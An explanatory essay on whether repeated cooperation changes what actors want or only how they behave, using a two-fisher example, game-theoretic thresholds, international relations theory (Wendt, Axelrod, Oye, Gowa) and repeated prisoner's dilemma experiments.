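# Does repeated cooperation change what actors want, or only how they behave?

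## The question and the ideas it rests on

People, firms and states that deal with one another repeatedly often learn to cooperate, even when each could gain in the short run by cheating. Economists, psychologists and international relations scholars have studied this cooperation for decades, and they disagree about whether it changes what the parties want. On one view, their wants stay the same, and each cooperates because the other can retaliate. On another, years of cooperation change what the parties care about, which norms they hold and how they see themselves. The same question now arises about companies that develop AI and about AI agents that interact with one another.

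Suppose two boat owners, Marit and Jon, fish the same bay. For twenty seasons both have kept to a catch limit, though either could have earned more in any one season by exceeding it. Then Jon announces that he will retire, or Marit buys a trawler so large that she no longer fears unrestricted competition for the fish. Either way, keeping to the limit is no longer in her financial interest. She may have kept to it only because Jon could respond by exceeding it too, or the years may have made her care about his livelihood or about being someone who honours agreements. Her behaviour until now would have been the same in both cases, but in the first she will now exceed the limit, while in the second she may still keep to it.

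### What can change in an actor

An interest is what an actor wants for its own sake. Economists call this a preference, and it can be written as a ranking of outcomes. A belief is what an actor expects about the world or about another actor, and a strategy is a plan that specifies what to do after every possible history of play. A norm is a shared standard of right or proper conduct in a kind of situation. Drawing on sociology, the political scientist Alexander Wendt defines identity in *Anarchy is what States Make of it* (1992) as the fairly stable understandings and expectations that actors have of themselves in a role, such as professor, citizen or sovereign state.

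Suppose Marit begins as an egoist, an actor whose interests include only her own payoff. Her strategy is to keep to the limit in the first season and then do whatever Jon did the season before. Game theorists call this tit for tat. It is a simple form of reciprocity, which means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection.

Her beliefs can change while her wants and plans stay the same. After twenty seasons she puts the chance that Jon will keep the limit next year at 95 per cent, up from 60. She can also change only her strategy, by resolving to answer any future lapse with two seasons of overfishing instead of one. Since she hardly expects a lapse, she can expect about the same catch under either plan, and she need not want anything new to make the switch. A norm can change around her too. If the other owners in the harbour come to regard overfishing as shameful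 while she is away at sea, her own wants, expectations and plans stay the same until she returns. Her identity can also change if she joins the fishers' association and begins to think of herself as a member, yet she would still take the bigger catch if she could get away with it.

Last, suppose Marit starts to care about Jon's losses and would now turn down extra profit that came at his expense. She still expects the same behavior from him and plans to respond to a lapse in the same way. Only her ranking of outcomes has changed, and nothing she does in an ordinary season will reveal it.

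Outside such examples, these changes are often hard to separate. When Marit hears of the harbour's new norm, she may obey it to avoid her neighbours' contempt, which requires only a new belief about them. Her interests do change if she internalises the norm, which means she comes to follow it for its own sake, without needing reward or punishment. They also change if she develops a collective identity, which means she sees herself as part of a group and counts its welfare as her own. Belonging to the association does not by itself give her a collective identity.

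### Two games with the same outcomes

Marit and Jon each cooperate by keeping the limit or defect by overfishing. Each earns 4 units of profit if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Two egoists who face these payoffs once are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 4, or 1 rather than 0), yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

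An assurance game, often called the stag hunt, can have the same four outcomes, but each player ranks the top two in a different order. Each player wants to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects.

| Outcome | Marit's profit | Jon's profit | Marit's ranking in the prisoner's dilemma | Marit's ranking in the assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marit defects, Jon cooperates | 5 | 0 | 1st | 2nd |
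| Both cooperate | 4 | 4 | 2nd | 1st |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 3rd | 3rd |
| Marit cooperates, Jon defects | 0 | 5 | 4th | 4th |

That one swap makes Marit's choice in a single season depend on how much she trusts Jon. Let p be the probability she gives to his cooperating. As an egoist, she expects 4p from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, from defecting, so defecting is better by 1 unit however much she trusts him. Suppose instead that she has come to dislike cheating a partner who cooperates, and dislikes it as much as losing 2 units of profit, so that the 5 is worth only 3 to her. She then expects 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from defecting, and does better to cooperate only if p is greater than one half.

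Wendt sees the mutual recognition of states as an assurance game, in which each state will acknowledge the others' sovereignty as long as they acknowledge its own. He concludes that this norm requires comparatively little trust.

Repetition can make a game look like the assurance game without changing what the actors want. If Marit adds the profits of later seasons to those of this one, keeping the limit with a partner who reciprocates may be the outcome she ranks highest. Wendt concedes this in a note, where he calls the change a transformation of interest that happens entirely within the actor, not through interaction with anyone else. By the definition of interest given above, Marit's interest has not changed, because she still wants profit for herself and is counting more seasons of it.

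### The dispute as Wendt put it

In his article, Wendt challenged an assumption that he thought two rival schools of international relations shared. Neorealists hold that anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, forces each state to look after itself and compete. Neoliberals answer that institutions can still bring self-interested states to cooperate. Wendt objected that both schools take states' identities and interests as given, rather than as shaped by how states deal with one another, so both can credit institutions only with changing how states behave.

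Wendt's disagreement is clearest where he retells game theorists' account of cooperation. He cites Michael Taylor and Robert Axelrod, who had shown that egoists can escape the prisoner's dilemma if they play tit for tat and are likely enough to meet again. One side cooperates to show it is willing. If the other defects, the first does too, to signal that it will not let itself be exploited. Over many rounds, each side forms stable expectations of the other, and these expectations lead to habits of cooperation or defection. Wendt accepts all of this and notes how close it is to the sociology of George Herbert Mead, who described how people form a sense of self through interaction.

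The accounts disagree about what happens next. Game theorists, as Wendt describes them, put a "black box" around how interests form and study how expectations guide behaviour. They treat the norms that develop between players as external rules, which last because new ones would take effort to set up. Constructivists, the school to which Wendt belongs, ask how expectations also change the players themselves. In their account, egoists who learn to cooperate also come to understand themselves and each other differently, and to describe their own interests in terms of shared commitments. Wendt argues that a positive interdependence of outcomes tends to become a positive interdependence of utilities: each party at first benefits from the other's cooperation, and later values the other's doing well for its own sake. Constructivists hold that such norms last because abandoning them would mean losing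 part of one's identity.

This is a theoretical argument, and Wendt states it more strongly in some places than in others. In one sentence, he treats learning to cooperate and acquiring new interests as one and the same thing. Later, cooperation only "tends to" redefine egoists' reasons, and four decades of European cooperation "may" have produced a collective identity. Only the weaker wording is safe, since Marit could keep the limit for twenty seasons and remain an egoist throughout without contradiction. Wendt names two constraints. First, the change is slow and comes as a by-product of policies that the actors pursue for other reasons. Second, the parties must not start out hostile, because an actor who counts the other's gain as its own loss is unlikely to accept the exposure that cooperation brings.

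The game theorists' side has a matching weakness. They assume fixed interests in order to build a model, and a model in which egoists cooperate proves that cooperation does not require new interests. It does not show whether real actors acquired new interests anyway. Axelrod did allow that players might internalise norms and that this might make institutions sturdier, but Wendt objected that this cannot be derived from a theory that takes interests as given. Ernst Haas (1991), in *When Knowledge Is Power*, a study of change in international organisations, regarded the two kinds of explanation as complements. He observed that in game theory, only the preferences players hold when they choose matter, whereas he was asking how those preferences came about.

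### Simple and complex learning

Wendt calls it simple learning when actors change their behaviour but still want the same things, and complex learning when their identities and interests change too. He reads neorealists as allowing only for simple learning, because they expect the system to drive out any state that stops putting itself first.

He credits the phrase "complex learning" to Joseph Nye. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) examined five areas of the Cold War nuclear rivalry and found different degrees of learning in them: the destructive power of the weapons, the problems of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the structure of the deterrent forces. Jack Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, traces the distinction itself to a 1963 book by Karl Deutsch and points to a parallel in the work of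 the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. They call it single-loop learning when an organisation corrects its methods, and double-loop learning when it also reconsiders the aims behind them.

Haas similarly distinguishes adaptation from learning, using the World Bank as an example. In 1945 the bank's task was to rebuild Europe, by 1955 it was to spur industrial growth in developing countries, and by 1975 it was to eliminate poverty there. Haas would call this sequence adaptation if the bank's managers had merely added each task to the last. He would call it learning if they had re-examined the bank's purpose in light of a new theory of development, on which experts had come to agree, and fitted the old tasks under the new aim. An observer could not tell from the list of official tasks alone which had happened.

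Much of what these writers call a change of interests may be a change of beliefs. Nye later wrote, in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, that states learn when new knowledge gradually changes what they consider their national interest, and with it their policies, and that the United States and the Soviet Union took decades to adapt to nuclear weapons. But in political speech, "national interest" covers means as well as ends. In a small example from Nye's 1987 study, the US Air Force decided that it might be safe enough to keep rail-mobile missiles in garrison after its officers saw the Soviet Union do so. This changed their beliefs about safety without changing what they wanted. The same may be true of much larger shifts. In 1965 the Soviet general Talenskii called it a dangerous illusion to think that thermonuclear war could still serve political ends. A government that comes to agree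 with him will drop its plans for victory, and it can do so out of the same wish to survive that it had before.

It is therefore safest to speak of complex learning only where an actor has come to want something different for its own sake. The term does not imply that the change is good. Robert Keohane and Nye, whom Levy cites on this point, warned against equating learning with morally better action, and Wendt holds that states learn enmity through interaction just as they learn friendship.

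### What depends on the answer

As long as cooperation is beneficial, it may not matter why Marit keeps the limit. The two explanations lead to different predictions when the benefit disappears, and Wendt considered how a change in power might cause this. He was writing in 1992, when the Soviet threat to Western Europe had collapsed and a united Germany was rising. He argued that if the West European states had built their common institutions for egoistic reasons and still had only those reasons, they could abandon the institutions as the advantages and disadvantages changed. If forty years of cooperation had given them a European identity, they would hold to collective security even at some disadvantage to themselves, and "the European states of 1990 might no longer be the states of 1950". A breakdown would be evidence against changed interests, but survival would be little evidence for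 them unless the institutions had stopped benefiting the states, since egoists also keep arrangements that serve them.

A known last round is a clearer case. If Jon retires after this season, he cannot retaliate next year if Marit overfishes now, so an egoist in her place would overfish and take the 5. If Jon is also an egoist, he will expect this and overfish too, leaving them with 1 each after twenty seasons of 4 each. If both have come to rank mutual cooperation first, they can keep to the limit until the end, but only if each still trusts the other to do so.

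A chance to cheat unobserved has the same effect in an ongoing relationship, because Jon cannot retaliate against a catch he never hears about. Wendt's nearest equivalent is a violation that nobody would punish. He asks why the United States does not conquer the Bahamas, or Australia occupy Vanuatu. The weaker states could not stop them, and he thinks the cost of sanctions would probably be negligible. His answer is that the strong states recognise the weak ones as sovereign and so have no interest in conquering them, much as a person has no interest in exploiting friends because they are friends. An egoist might decline the same conquests because there is little to gain. Wendt anticipates this objection and replies that the lack of interest itself makes sense only in light of recognition, but he gives no case in which a stronger state held back when the prize was large and the act was safe.

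The answer also affects how people should maintain a working agreement. If reciprocity alone sustains it, the parties have to keep inspecting each other's catch and stay able to retaliate for as long as the agreement lasts. If their interests have changed, they can do less of both. A party that relaxes because it wrongly believes the other has changed ends up with a payoff of 0.

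## How egoists cooperate without any change of interests

Reciprocity alone can keep Marit and Jon to their catch limit only if they are likely enough to fish beside each other again. Game theorists call the chance that the same two players meet for another round the continuation probability, written δ. When δ is high, they say the "shadow of the future" is long.

### How likely another season has to be

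Suppose Jon keeps the limit until he first sees Marit exceed it, and then overfishes in every season that follows. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. If Marit keeps the limit too, she earns 4 this season, 4 next season with probability δ, 4 in the season after that with probability δ², and so on. Her expected total is 4/(1 − δ). If she overfishes now, she earns 5 this season. Jon then overfishes for good, her best reply is to do the same, and every later season brings her 1. Her expected total is 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so keeping the limit is at least as profitable if

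4/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 4 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which holds when δ is at least (5 − 4)/(5 − 1), or 1/4. The only profits in the calculation are Marit's. The numerator is what she gains by cheating for one season, and the denominator is how far her profit falls once Jon stops cooperating.

If the chance of another season is below one in four, a threat milder than grim trigger will not help. Axelrod (2000) points out in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* that grim trigger can sustain cooperation under worse conditions than any other strategy can, because no punishment is more severe.

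Now let δ be 7/8, so the two owners can expect eight seasons together, including this one. Each chooses at the start between grim trigger and overfishing every season.

| Marit's plan | Jon's plan | Marit's expected profit | Jon's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Grim trigger | 32 | 32 |
| Always overfish | Grim trigger | 12 | 7 |
| Always overfish | Always overfish | 8 | 8 |
| Grim trigger | Always overfish | 7 | 12 |

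The 12 is 5 in the first season plus 1 in each of the seven expected seasons after it. The owner who starts by cooperating gets 0 in the first season and then the same seven units. Marit therefore ranks the outcomes 32, 12, 8, 7, which is the order of an assurance game, although in any one season she would still rather have 5 than 4. Wendt conceded in his note that a prisoner's dilemma can become an assurance game in this way.

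She also needs very little trust. If p is the probability that Jon has chosen grim trigger, her expected payoff is 7 + 25p if she chooses it too and 8 + 4p if she always overfishes, so grim trigger is better once p exceeds 1/21, or about 5 per cent. In general, this threshold is (1 − δ)/(3δ), so she needs more trust as the future shortens. The threshold is one half when δ is 0.4, and when δ is 1/4 she would have to be certain that Jon has chosen grim trigger.

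### Tit for tat and the computer tournaments

Grim trigger is useful in proofs but risky in practice, as Axelrod found when he invited game theorists and computer hobbyists to submit programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit for tat won both of his tournaments, which had 14 and 62 entries, while grim trigger finished 7th and then 52nd. The best predictor of a program's score was whether it was "nice", Axelrod's word for never defecting first. Grim trigger was nice, yet it came last of the 39 nice programs in the second tournament. Some of its opponents defected occasionally to test whether they would be punished. Grim trigger never cooperated with them again, but this threat didn't deter them because it had no way to announce it beforehand.

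Under tit for tat, Jon retaliates only once for a single defection. Marit can therefore overfish for one season, keep the limit in the next while Jon retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation, which grim trigger would not allow. She gets 5 and then 0 instead of 4 and then 4. Since the second season arrives only with probability δ, she gains nothing by overfishing if 4 + 4δ is at least 5, so the threshold is again 1/4. With other payoffs the two thresholds can differ, and Axelrod requires δ to reach the higher one.

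The tournaments are good evidence that cooperation can prosper without goodwill, since a program of a few lines has none. They are weaker evidence that tit for tat is the best strategy, because each program's score depended on which other programs people happened to enter.

### What makes the future count

Axelrod and Keohane's *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) lists four conditions that make the shadow of the future effective in promoting cooperation: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about the others' actions, and quick feedback when those actions change.

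The first is the δ in the calculation above, together with any impatience of the actor's own. Kenneth Oye's *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy*, the introduction to the collection containing Axelrod and Keohane's article, gives the example of political leaders in their final term, who are likely to care less about later rounds than leaders who expect to be re-elected.

Regular stakes matter because Marit weighs a gain now against losses spread over later seasons. At δ = 7/8 she expects seven more seasons, and cheating would lose her 3 units in each, or 21 in all. In an ordinary season she would gain only 1 unit by cheating. But if an exceptional shoal came into the bay and cheating would bring her 30 extra units, an egoist would cheat. Oye thinks a surprise attack can be like this when military technology favours the attacker, because a successful attack changes what the victim can do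 afterwards. Annual decisions on military budgets are closer to the ordinary season.

Cooperation also depends on information. Suppose bad weather could just as easily explain a poor season for Jon, so he has only a chance q of discovering that Marit cheated. She then risks an expected loss of 21q to gain 1 unit. Even a 5 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter her, but if cheating gained her 10 units, she would cheat whenever q was below about one half.

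Slow feedback lets her profit for longer before the punishment starts. If Jon takes two seasons to find out, she collects 5 twice, and the threshold for δ rises from 1/4 to 1/2. For a delay of k seasons, δᵏ must be at least 1/4. An experiment in *A Continuous Dilemma* shows how much speed can matter. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma in which their earnings accumulated continuously over 60 seconds, and in most cases the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 per cent. Splitting the game into eight periods cut cooperation by more than half, and in games played only once it was close to zero. With one-second periods, it was nearly as high as in continuous play.

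### Whether self-interest explains what people do

The thresholds show when egoists could cooperate. If participants in laboratory experiments are mostly egoists, their cooperation should rise and fall with δ and the payoffs, and have little to do with how generous they are.

The first prediction holds up well. In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, some subjects played games in which a random draw decided whether play continued, while others played games of a fixed length. Subjects were significantly less opportunistic when the future was uncertain, and the size of the effect closely followed the theory. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2007) reports that cooperation fell to low levels as subjects gained experience in games where egoists could not sustain it in equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains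 by departing alone). This steady decline would be harder to explain if subjects had cooperated mainly because they cared about each other, though people who care can also give up when their partners do not reciprocate.

*Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) tested the second prediction more directly. Its 278 subjects, mostly undergraduates in the Boston area, played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas with δ at 7/8. To cooperate, a player paid 2 units so that the other received 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. The computer reversed one intended move in eight at random, and players knew only when their own moves had been reversed. With these errors, permanent defection was the only equilibrium when the benefit was 3, but egoists could cooperate when it was larger. Afterwards each subject played a dictator game, which economists use to measure generosity,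 dividing $6 between themselves and a stranger who would receive nothing else.

In the last four games of a session, 54 per cent of opening moves were cooperative when the benefit was 3, and between 75 and 79 per cent when it was larger. When the benefit was 3, subjects who gave a stranger something cooperated an estimated 16 percentage points more than those who gave nothing. At the larger benefits, where cooperation could be profitable, the estimated difference was about 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Subjects who gave nothing were, if anything, slightly less likely to defect throughout. Asked why they cooperated, at least 75 per cent of subjects in these sessions rated earning the most points in the long run above helping the other player.

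The questionnaire also contains evidence against a purely selfish account. In the sessions where cooperation could pay, subjects who put more weight on not upsetting the other player or on doing the morally right thing cooperated more overall. Dreber and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out more complicated social preferences, such as a wish to reward good intentions. A gift to a stranger is also a poor measure of what Marit might feel for Jon. The results suggest that people can cooperate without much general generosity. But partners were anonymous and met for about eight rounds on average, so the experiment does not show whether twenty seasons would make two people care about each other.

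Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, separated motives within a single game. They put 180 subjects recruited at Tilburg University in fixed pairs. In the main version, the first mover in each round stated what to do if the game was about to end and what to do if it would continue. The second mover stated a choice for each of four cases, depending on whether the game would continue and whether the first mover had cooperated. The players learned which case applied only after making these choices.

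A second mover who answers cooperation with cooperation in every round but the last cooperates for the sake of future rounds. One who also does so in the last round must have some other reason, since the partner has already cooperated and cannot retaliate. The method therefore removes the usual doubt about whether people who defect at the end are selfish or expect their partners to defect. Reuben and Suetens concluded that most of the cooperation was strategic and that people tended to keep the same motive from round to round.

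But the experimenters had deliberately set δ below the threshold at which two players who know each other to be egoists could cooperate. A selfish subject could still have good reason to cooperate if the partner was likely enough to reciprocate even in the last round. Most subjects may have been pursuing money, but cooperating made sense for them only because they thought some of the others were not.

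### When everyone knows the last round

That dependence is greatest when both players know from the start how long the game will last. In a ten-round game, two egoists will both defect in round ten, just as Marit and Jon would in the season before his retirement. Since they will do so whatever happens in round nine, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Oye thinks this matters little between governments, because they seldom know which dealing will be their last.

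Contrary to this argument, people usually cooperate for most of a fixed-length game and defect near the end. David Kreps and three other economists offered an explanation in 1982. If an egoist thinks a partner is likely enough to cooperate until someone defects, the egoist does best to cooperate too and defect only late in the game. But egoists who learn that others are planning this should try to defect a round earlier, and then a round earlier still, until no one cooperates at all.

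An afternoon in a laboratory is too short to show how cooperation develops over the long run, so Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, brought the same people back online for twenty consecutive weekdays. Each day, participants played twenty games of ten rounds, with a new anonymous partner for every game. Mutual cooperation paid each player 5 per round and mutual defection paid 3, while a lone defector earned 7 and the partner 1. Of the 113 people who started, 94 finished, after an average of 375 games each.

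For the first week, players defected earlier and earlier. From about day seven, there was no detectable change in the pattern. Of the 94 players, 58 behaved much as Kreps's egoists would, moving towards defection in the last few rounds. The other 36, almost 40 per cent, consistently cooperated until their partner defected, although they earned less than the rest on every day after the first. The overall rate of cooperation stayed above 84 per cent.

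Mao and colleagues then simulated a population that learned from past opponents. Without persistent cooperators, cooperation unravelled back to the first round over 400 games. When 40 per cent of the players were persistent cooperators, most of the simulated egoists cooperated until the last two or three rounds, and this pattern held for 4,000 games. The tipping point was about 10 per cent. The simulation assumes that persistent cooperators never give in, so it cannot show how long real people would persist.

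It is unclear why the 36 behaved as they did. In an exit survey, some players mentioned the other person's welfare, others mentioned fairness or guilt, a few said that cooperation was the sensible policy in such a long experiment, and some gave no reason beyond the rule itself. Players could have guessed that they would meet the same people again, so they may have acted out of self-interest, and Mao and colleagues decline to name a motive. Repetition does not seem to have created the motive, because these players cooperated in this way from the first day to the last. Experience made others less cooperative. One player reported starting out cooperative and giving up after being cheated repeatedly in the final rounds.

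### Too many equilibria and too little information

Even with no last round in sight, the theory allows many outcomes. In the table for δ = 7/8, an owner who expects the other always to overfish gets 8 rather than 7 by overfishing too, so permanent conflict is an equilibrium, just as permanent cooperation is. Reuben and Suetens note that with a high enough δ, egoists can also sustain any payoff between those two. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin complained in 1993 that the theory makes no sharp predictions. With the same δ, an analyst could use the shadow of the future to explain either the peace in Marit's bay or a fishing war there.

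Experiments confirm that the possibility of cooperation is not enough to produce it. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation does not always rise with experience, even where it is an equilibrium. In their later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018), they pooled data from many experiments and found that cooperation is more likely where equilibrium permits it. Much of the remaining variation seems to depend on trust. Cooperation is more common when players need less confidence in their partner (the p calculated above for Marit) to make cooperating first worthwhile.

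Some people also misjudge which strategy would earn them the most. When the benefit of cooperation was highest, 23 per cent of Dreber and colleagues' subjects defected throughout. They could expect about 21 units per game, against nearly 30 for subjects who retaliated only after two defections in a row. Dreber and colleagues suspect that these subjects held false beliefs about their partners and, because of the random errors, never found out. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had subjects play against robots. The subjects knew that the robots used grim trigger, so they had no uncertainty about their partner's strategy and no human partner to care about. The paper describes two departures from theory as familiar: people sometimes cooperate in games played only once, and sometimes cooperate too little when δ is high.

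Errors can make cooperation impossible as well as hard to learn. In Dreber and colleagues' experiment, when the benefit was 3, the threshold for δ would have been 2/3 without errors, below the actual δ of 7/8. But one move in eight was reversed, which left permanent defection as the only equilibrium. With larger benefits, many subjects responded to errors by waiting for a second or third defection before they retaliated, a leniency that is rare when there are no errors. Under grim trigger, one error ends cooperation for good, and two players who use tit for tat can keep taking turns retaliating after a single mistake.

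Oye describes worse obstacles to cooperation between governments. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about what counted as breaking the terms of détente, and the United States and the European Community disagreed about whether certain domestic policies were hidden export subsidies. A government may also know what its rival has done but be unable to respond in kind, because arms suppliers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has cancelled one.

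Retaliation is also harder to aim in a group. If forty owners share the bay and one cheats, an owner who responds by overfishing also hurts the thirty-eight who did not cheat. Wolitzky's *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022) surveys models of this problem and emphasises that cooperation depends on who interacts with whom, what they can find out, and which rewards and punishments are feasible.

### Whether states are egoists in Axelrod's sense

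*Anarchy, egoism, and third images* (1986), political scientist Joanne Gowa's review of Axelrod's book on cooperation, raises a different objection. States that fear one another may care more about each other's payoffs than Axelrod's egoists do, because a rival's gain today can become a military threat later. Gowa uses Michael Taylor's term "negative altruists" for players who value the other player's losses.

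Wanting a rival to earn less raises the threshold for δ. Let α be the weight that Marit puts on each unit of Jon's profit, relative to a unit of her own. For an egoist, α is 0. If α is −1/2, mutual cooperation is worth 4 − 2 = 2 to her, cheating is still worth 5 because Jon earns nothing, and mutual defection is worth 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The threshold becomes (5 − 2)/(5 − 1/2) = 2/3, up from 1/4. If α is −1, she cares only about the difference between their profits. The threshold is then 1, and no uncertain future is long enough to sustain cooperation. Axelrod noted this extreme case in a footnote. Gowa points out that negative altruists need not all be so extreme, so rivals who are patient enough may still cooperate.

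Axelrod could reply that he defined the payoffs to include whatever consideration each player has for the other. The mathematics then still holds, but nobody can apply the threshold to two states without first finding out how much each minds the other's gains. This definition also weakens the claim about egoists, because a payoff of 4 might include some pleasure in the partner's success.

Gowa also doubts that the relations between states alone determine what they do. The "third image" in her title is Kenneth Waltz's term for explanations that begin with the international system. If domestic groups want more weapons badly enough, a government may prefer an arms race to mutual restraint. It is then not in a prisoner's dilemma and gains nothing from reciprocity. In other cases, a dominant state may keep order among its allies without relying on reciprocity between equals. Gowa accepts that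 the strength of this last criticism depends on how common such dominance is.

### Where the payoffs come from

All these calculations start from fixed payoffs. Oye says openly that his collection treats national preferences as given and concerns cooperation without altruism. But he lists things that might alter a government's payoffs, including economic ideas, military technology and downturns in the business cycle. He also allows that states may internalise the norms of an international regime (a set of shared rules and institutions for some area of policy), which would change their payoffs. Axelrod thought that the tacit truces in the trenches of the First World War had changed what soldiers valued.

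But neither of them derives such changes from the model, which was Wendt's complaint. If cheating Jon had been worth 5 units to Marit in her first season and only 3 after her twentieth, an analyst could put the new figure into the matrix and predict her behaviour correctly, but would still not know why the figure had fallen or whether her years with Jon had anything to do with it.

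## How to tell changed interests from changed beliefs

Nobody could find out why Marit's gain from cheating had fallen by watching her keep the limit for another twenty seasons.

Suppose, as before, that she values her own profit plus α times Jon's. If Jon keeps the limit, keeping it is worth 4 + 4α to her, and overfishing is worth 5. If Jon overfishes, keeping the limit is worth 5α to her, and overfishing is worth 1 + α. Either way, she does better by keeping the limit if α is above 1/4. She would then cooperate whatever she expected Jon to do, even if she knew they had only one season.

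The threshold for an egoist's δ was also 1/4. The two thresholds match because in this game Marit always loses 1 unit and Jon gains 4 when she keeps the limit. If she cares about Jon, she weights his 4 units by α. If she is an egoist, she weights the 4 units that his restraint will bring her next season by δ, the probability that they arrive. With other payoffs, the two thresholds can differ.

So two egoists with a δ of 7/8 can keep the limit, and so can two caring owners with an α of 1/2 who will never meet again. Only the egoists would retaliate against cheating, but nobody cheats while cooperation is steady, so we can't observe this difference.

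The motives can also combine. If Marit and Jon each have an α of 1/10, neither would cooperate in a single season, but grim trigger can sustain cooperation once δ reaches about 0.15. At a δ of 0.2, they can cooperate only because they care a little about each other and also expect to meet again.

### Three changes that look alike

Suppose Marit overfished for years and now keeps to the limit. She may have come to believe that Jon will keep to it too, which is a new belief about her partner. A biologist may instead have shown her that a heavy catch this year leaves fewer fish next year, so overfishing earns her less than she had thought. That gives her a new belief about what serves her ends, but she still wants only profit. Or she may have begun to value Jon's livelihood for its own sake, which is a new end.

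Different discoveries would reverse these changes. If she caught Jon overfishing at night, she would lose her new confidence in him. If the biologist withdrew the estimate, she would go back to her old view of the fishery. Neither discovery alone would return her to egoism, though she might well care less about a neighbour who had cheated her.

A payoff table cannot show whether an actor has new goals or new beliefs about what serves its old ones. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) examines why states that want only security can still threaten each other. Jervis expects more cooperation when states gain little by exploiting others and lose little by being exploited, when mutual cooperation brings large benefits, and when its absence does serious harm. He separately lists each side's expectation that the other will cooperate. This separates beliefs about the partner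 from payoffs, but the payoffs could still change because of either new goals or new beliefs about how to achieve the old ones.

Axelrod and Keohane conflated interests with beliefs when they wrote that "perceptions define interests". One of their examples is the belief, common among European leaders before 1914, that the attacker would have a great advantage in war. A government that believed this had reason to strike early and to fear waiting, even if all it wanted was to survive. Its belief about what served its ends had changed. If it thought its neighbours believed the same, it also had more reason to expect them to attack. Some Europeans did admire war for its own sake, but that is different from thinking an offensive would succeed. Generals learned from trench warfare how strong defence was, but it would be odd to say that their countries had acquired new interests.

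Axelrod and Keohane's other example is harder to classify. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, the great powers formed the Concert of Europe, in which they consulted one another and passed up some opportunities for gain. Drawing on later work by Jervis, Axelrod and Keohane treat such concerts as cases in which a major war moved governments from a prisoner's dilemma towards a stag hunt. Governments had seen again how destructive a general war is, which affected their beliefs about what served their ends. The victors could also predict one another better after fighting as allies, and their fear that France would recover gave each a practical reason to stay on good terms with the others. Governments could have cooperated for these reasons without acquiring new ends, although some statesmen may also have come to value the peace of Europe for itself.

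Such concerts weaken over time, but this does not show whether cooperation had changed governments' interests or only their beliefs. The weakening could occur because governments forget how costly war was, or because the generation that valued peace for its own sake retires and dies.

### Outcomes and policies

Some of the confusion comes from the word "preference", which can refer to outcomes or to policies. Robert Powell's *Anarchy in international relations theory* (1994), a review of the debate between neorealists and neoliberals, separates the two. A government may favour an arms build-up one year and a treaty the next without changing how it ranks the possible outcomes. Either of Marit's possible changes of belief would change which policy she prefers, but only a new goal would change how she ranks outcomes.

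Andrew Moravcsik, in *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997), draws the same line and uses the word "preferences" only for outcomes. He counts a government's declared interest in containing an adversary or maintaining the balance of power as a strategy. He defines preferences as existing before any specific interaction between states and not depending on what other states do in it. This keeps bargaining tactics out of the definition, but it leaves open whether a long series of interactions might change the preferences a state brings to the next one.

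In practice, it is hard to tell what an actor wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else. Marit may want plenty of fish in the bay for the sake of profit, and profit for the sake of her children. An economist studying one season can treat profit as the outcome Marit wants, even if she doesn't want it for its own sake. No one can directly observe what she ultimately wants. Jeffry Frieden (1999), in *Actors and Preferences in International Relations*, gives the example of Germany in the 1930s. Germany may have responded to the European balance of power much as other countries would have, or it may have acted on unusually aggressive aims. An observer who already holds a view about those aims will interpret the same actions to fit that view.

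Frieden describes three ways to establish an actor's preferences: assuming them, observing them, or deducing them from an earlier theory. He generally favours deduction. Observation can become circular. If the only evidence that Marit cares about Jon is that she cooperates with him, her care cannot also explain her cooperation.

### Whether to assume that tastes are stable

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people. If economists can attribute any change in behaviour to a change in taste, they can explain anything afterwards but predict very little. Under Stigler and Becker's rule, they have to look instead for a change in prices, incomes or knowledge.

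One of Stigler and Becker's examples is people who enjoy music more as they hear more of it. They suggest that experience makes people better at appreciating music, so each hour of listening yields more enjoyment, and people listen more even though their underlying tastes haven't changed. Marit and Jon may likewise have learned to read each other's signals and share news of the weather, which makes working together more profitable than it was in their first season.

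This is a good reason to look for ordinary causes first. But an economist can extend the method to cover the very change it was meant to exclude. Becker could say that Marit has built up a stock of sympathy that lets her enjoy Jon's success, while her basic taste for enjoyment has not changed. Even so, she would now give up profit for him that she would have kept twenty seasons ago. If she does so for his sake, her interests have changed in the sense that matters for the dispute with Wendt.

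Constructivists can accept fixed interests as a simplification for studying one negotiation, but they object to extending it over decades. Wendt argues in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999) that states' shared ideas of one another as enemies, rivals or friends help shape their interests. A model that assumes fixed interests leaves out that process.

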